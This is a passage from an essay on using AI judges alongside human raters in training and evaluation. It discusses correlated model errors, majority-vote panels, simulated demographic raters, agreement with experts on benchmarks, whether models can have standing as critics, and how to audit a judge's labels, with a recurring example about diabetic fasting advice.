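Rolin describes a stricter remedy, Hicks's good faith principle. Participants must follow the community's rules and must also not reject the moral and political principles behind them, including formal equality and room for reasonable disagreement. This would keep out people who use the venue to deny others a hearing. But it openly builds liberal values into the conditions, so adopting it means accepting part of Sample's point. An editor who can't see people's motives may also be tempted to call any tiresome critic insincere.

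Judging what people do is safer. Tempered equality allows someone who repeats an objection without responding to the published answer to lose the right to a new reply until they bring new evidence or a new case. The log should record each such decision and the reason for it. If nearly everyone who loses standing criticised the same rule, outsiders should review that rule again.

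## Using AI judges alongside human raters

Models now do much of the work of raters. In training, a model called an AI judge can read two replies and pick the better one, often by applying written principles such as a constitution. The reward model then learns from the judge's choices instead of a person's, which is known as AI feedback. The judge supplies one perspective no matter how many pairs it labels, just as a single human rater would if they labelled the whole dataset. In testing, an AI judge scores the finished chatbot. If the chatbot was trained on the same judge's feedback, the test applies the same perspective again.

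Some developers try to add perspectives by using a panel of models and keeping a training pair only if enough of them agree. Others try to do so by prompting one model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old woman from Lahore. Researchers have measured how far both methods succeed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of the 71 models they compared both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by two to seven percentage points after adjusting for things like accuracy. Pairs of more accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often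 when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

An AI judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, so shared mistakes distort test results. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. In the fasting case, a judge that leans towards medical caution would give high marks to a chatbot with the same lean.

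Newer AI judges are more accurate than older ones but no more independent of each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Each picked the better reply in 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated raters, the three together provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from debatable labels, but these results are still a poor basis for leaving safety ratings to models.

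*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, so this evidence is weak.

### Panels and their best members

If models' errors were independent, a majority vote would nearly always beat any single model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about short texts and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar comparison with 15 models.

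| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one of the 15 models got the right answer on 98.4% of the law questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

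The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the best model is only known once someone has checked all of them against trusted labels. A developer that can't do this may still prefer a panel to a judge picked at random, but it shouldn't treat the panel's agreement as proof. Kohli found that the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set and wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

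By the same measure, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. That suggests people's errors overlap less, but the test can't detect a mistake that most people share, because it treated the human majority's answer as correct.

Mixing strong and weak AI judges helps somewhat, but adding independent judges doesn't help much if they are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. On RewardBench, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel did better on the safety pairs, 71.3% to 68.0%, but the difference could be due to chance.

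Treating every AI vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two chatbots look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that counted votes found a significant difference but a test that counted items did not.

### Simulated raters

A model prompted to answer as a member of a group could in principle fill gaps in a pool of human raters. Xu and colleagues tried this alongside their group-wise model and report that the simulated ratings matched human ratings "moderately well". The best way to combine the two kinds of ratings varied between datasets.

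Simulated raters can match people's average score without reproducing their disagreement. Suppose 50 people score a reply 2 for harm and 50 score it 4, while 100 simulated raters all score it 3. Both groups average 3, but a developer who saw only the simulated scores would conclude that everyone finds the reply moderately harmful.

Prompting by demographics makes this problem likely, because most variation is within groups. In the invented pilot with raters from two countries, country accounted for 10% of the variance between raters. A simulation that reproduced each country's average but gave all raters from the same country the same strictness would show only a tenth of the real variance.

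Research on models' ordinary judgments is also discouraging. Kohli cites a 2023 study in which single models failed to reproduce the distribution of people's answers, and a 2025 study in which AI judges were poorly calibrated on items that divided people. A developer that wants to use simulated raters should compare the full spread of their scores on each item with at least 30 human ratings of that item.

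Even a simulation with the right spread would lack people's first-hand experience. The man whose father fasts every year can report what happened in his family, but a model prompted to be that man will invent a plausible story. That story isn't evidence about what patients do, though it may point to a possibility worth checking.

### What matching experts shows

Many tests of AI judges measure how often the judges match people's labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research proposals, which have no answer key. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

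Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, preferred the same proposal as that researcher in 60% of pairs. Other researchers would agree with that researcher in an estimated 77% of pairs, based on their scores for the same proposals.

A model that guesses would score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs about 95% of the time, and the luckiest of 19 such models would probably score close to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So progress on other tests hasn't obviously carried over to this one.

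A model can score below chance if it consistently applies the wrong criterion. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those 18, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, contrary to the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

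Agreement with expert labels measures how well a model predicts the judgment of a particular group, in this case ten researchers from two organisations in the same field. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels don't show whether the ones the researchers preferred would lead to better research. If the researchers share a mistaken view about which methods work, a model that doesn't share it will score lower.

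The labels also come from the easier cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion the overall figure was 49%, but agreement on strongly confident judgments rose from 59% to 68%. By the researchers' own classification, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The last two groups are disagreements about background assumptions and values, which a benchmark that filters for agreement will tend to leave out.

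Models look better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much compute their experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two findings don't conflict, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. A model that fails to match experts' preferences may still do good research.

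### Can a model belong to a critical community?

A model can contribute to criticism without belonging to the community, because an objection can be sound whatever its source. If an AI judge writes that the fasting plan only works for someone with a blood sugar meter, a pharmacist can check whether that is true. Asking a model for ten ways a reply could go wrong takes little effort. The developer can also use its variants of the fasting question to test what an AI judge's labels depend on, much as Baig and colleagues did by removing the prompt.

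Giving an AI judge standing is harder to justify. Under tempered equality, participants with standing are owed a hearing, and they keep their standing by answering criticism and changing their views for good reasons. Longino wrote about human communities, but the condition concerns how participants behave. A model can answer an objection in detail and withdraw a label when given new evidence. Models don't always revise their labels for good reasons, but people also change their minds for bad ones. Refusing to hear a model however it behaves would mean judging a critic by identity, which tempered equality is supposed to prevent.

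The case against is that models often change their labels for bad reasons and don't keep the changes they make for good ones. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge that concedes a point about fasting in one conversation will normally label the next item as before, unless the developer changes its instructions or retrains it. If the developer does either, the uptake happens in the developer's procedures. The developer also shapes what the model will concede, so the model's agreement with the developer is a weak check.

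A developer can test whether an AI judge responds to reasons. The developer could give the judge sound objections to labels that pharmacists know are wrong, and equally fluent but unsound objections to labels they know are right. If the judge drops 80% of the wrong labels and 70% of the right ones, it is mostly dropping labels whenever they are challenged, whether or not the objection is sound. If it drops 80% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones, it is responding to reasons, at least on that topic.

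For now, it seems best to use models as a source of objections without giving them standing. A rater or outside critic who finds a model's objection convincing can adopt it and press for a response. An AI judge that passed such tests on many topics, and whose corrections lasted, would weaken the case against giving models standing, though a thousand copies of it would still count as one participant.

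### Who should rate what

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority), which help to divide the work between AI judges and humans. AI judges suit extension, where they apply a written policy and the designers can overrule them. They can also supply evidence about facts on topics where they have been tested. They can guess at a community's views, but only a survey shows whether the guess is right. AI judges can't supply authority, because a model isn't a member of the public.

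How well judges do also varies with the task. Bavaresco (2025) describes JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items with human judgments, on which models matched people well at tasks such as checking whether a reply followed instructions but were inconsistent elsewhere. For the fasting replies, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Who should rate it | What an AI judge can do |
|---|---|---|
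| Does the reply list the signs that mean a person has to stop fasting? | AI judge | Label every item |
| Are the doses right? | Pharmacists | Flag doses that differ from the guideline |
| Will this person skip the fast if told to? | People who have fasted with diabetes, and clinicians who treat them | Suggest assumptions to check |
| Would observant Muslims find the advice disrespectful? | A representative sample of them | Help to word the survey |
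| How much risk should the chatbot help an adult take? | The company, or a representative public panel | List arguments on each side |

### Checking the boundary

The developer will sometimes give the AI judge items that people should have labeled. To estimate how often the judge is wrong, the developer should have people relabel a random sample of its items without seeing its labels. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 items and people relabel 300. If they find 12 serious errors, the error rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.9%, so probably between 230 and 690 of the judge's labels are seriously wrong. If they find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

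The sample should include items on which several AI judges agreed, since unanimous panels can be wrong. It should also include extra items from topics where a shared assumption is likely. If 100 of the 10,000 items concern religious fasting, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Getting half the fasting items wrong would add only half a percentage point to a judge's overall error rate, which the developer would probably never notice. Having five raters relabel all 100 would cost $250 at the rates used earlier, though pharmacists would charge more.

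Statistical corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. The developer should repeat the check whenever it replaces the judge or the chatbot, because the new model may fail on different items.

The people who relabel the sample need the relevant knowledge. Raters who think a patient can simply skip the fast would confirm the mistakes of a judge with the same bias. When a person and the judge disagree, the developer shouldn't assume the person is right. The judge may have flagged a wrong dose that the man whose father fasts didn't notice, and a pharmacist can check the dose.
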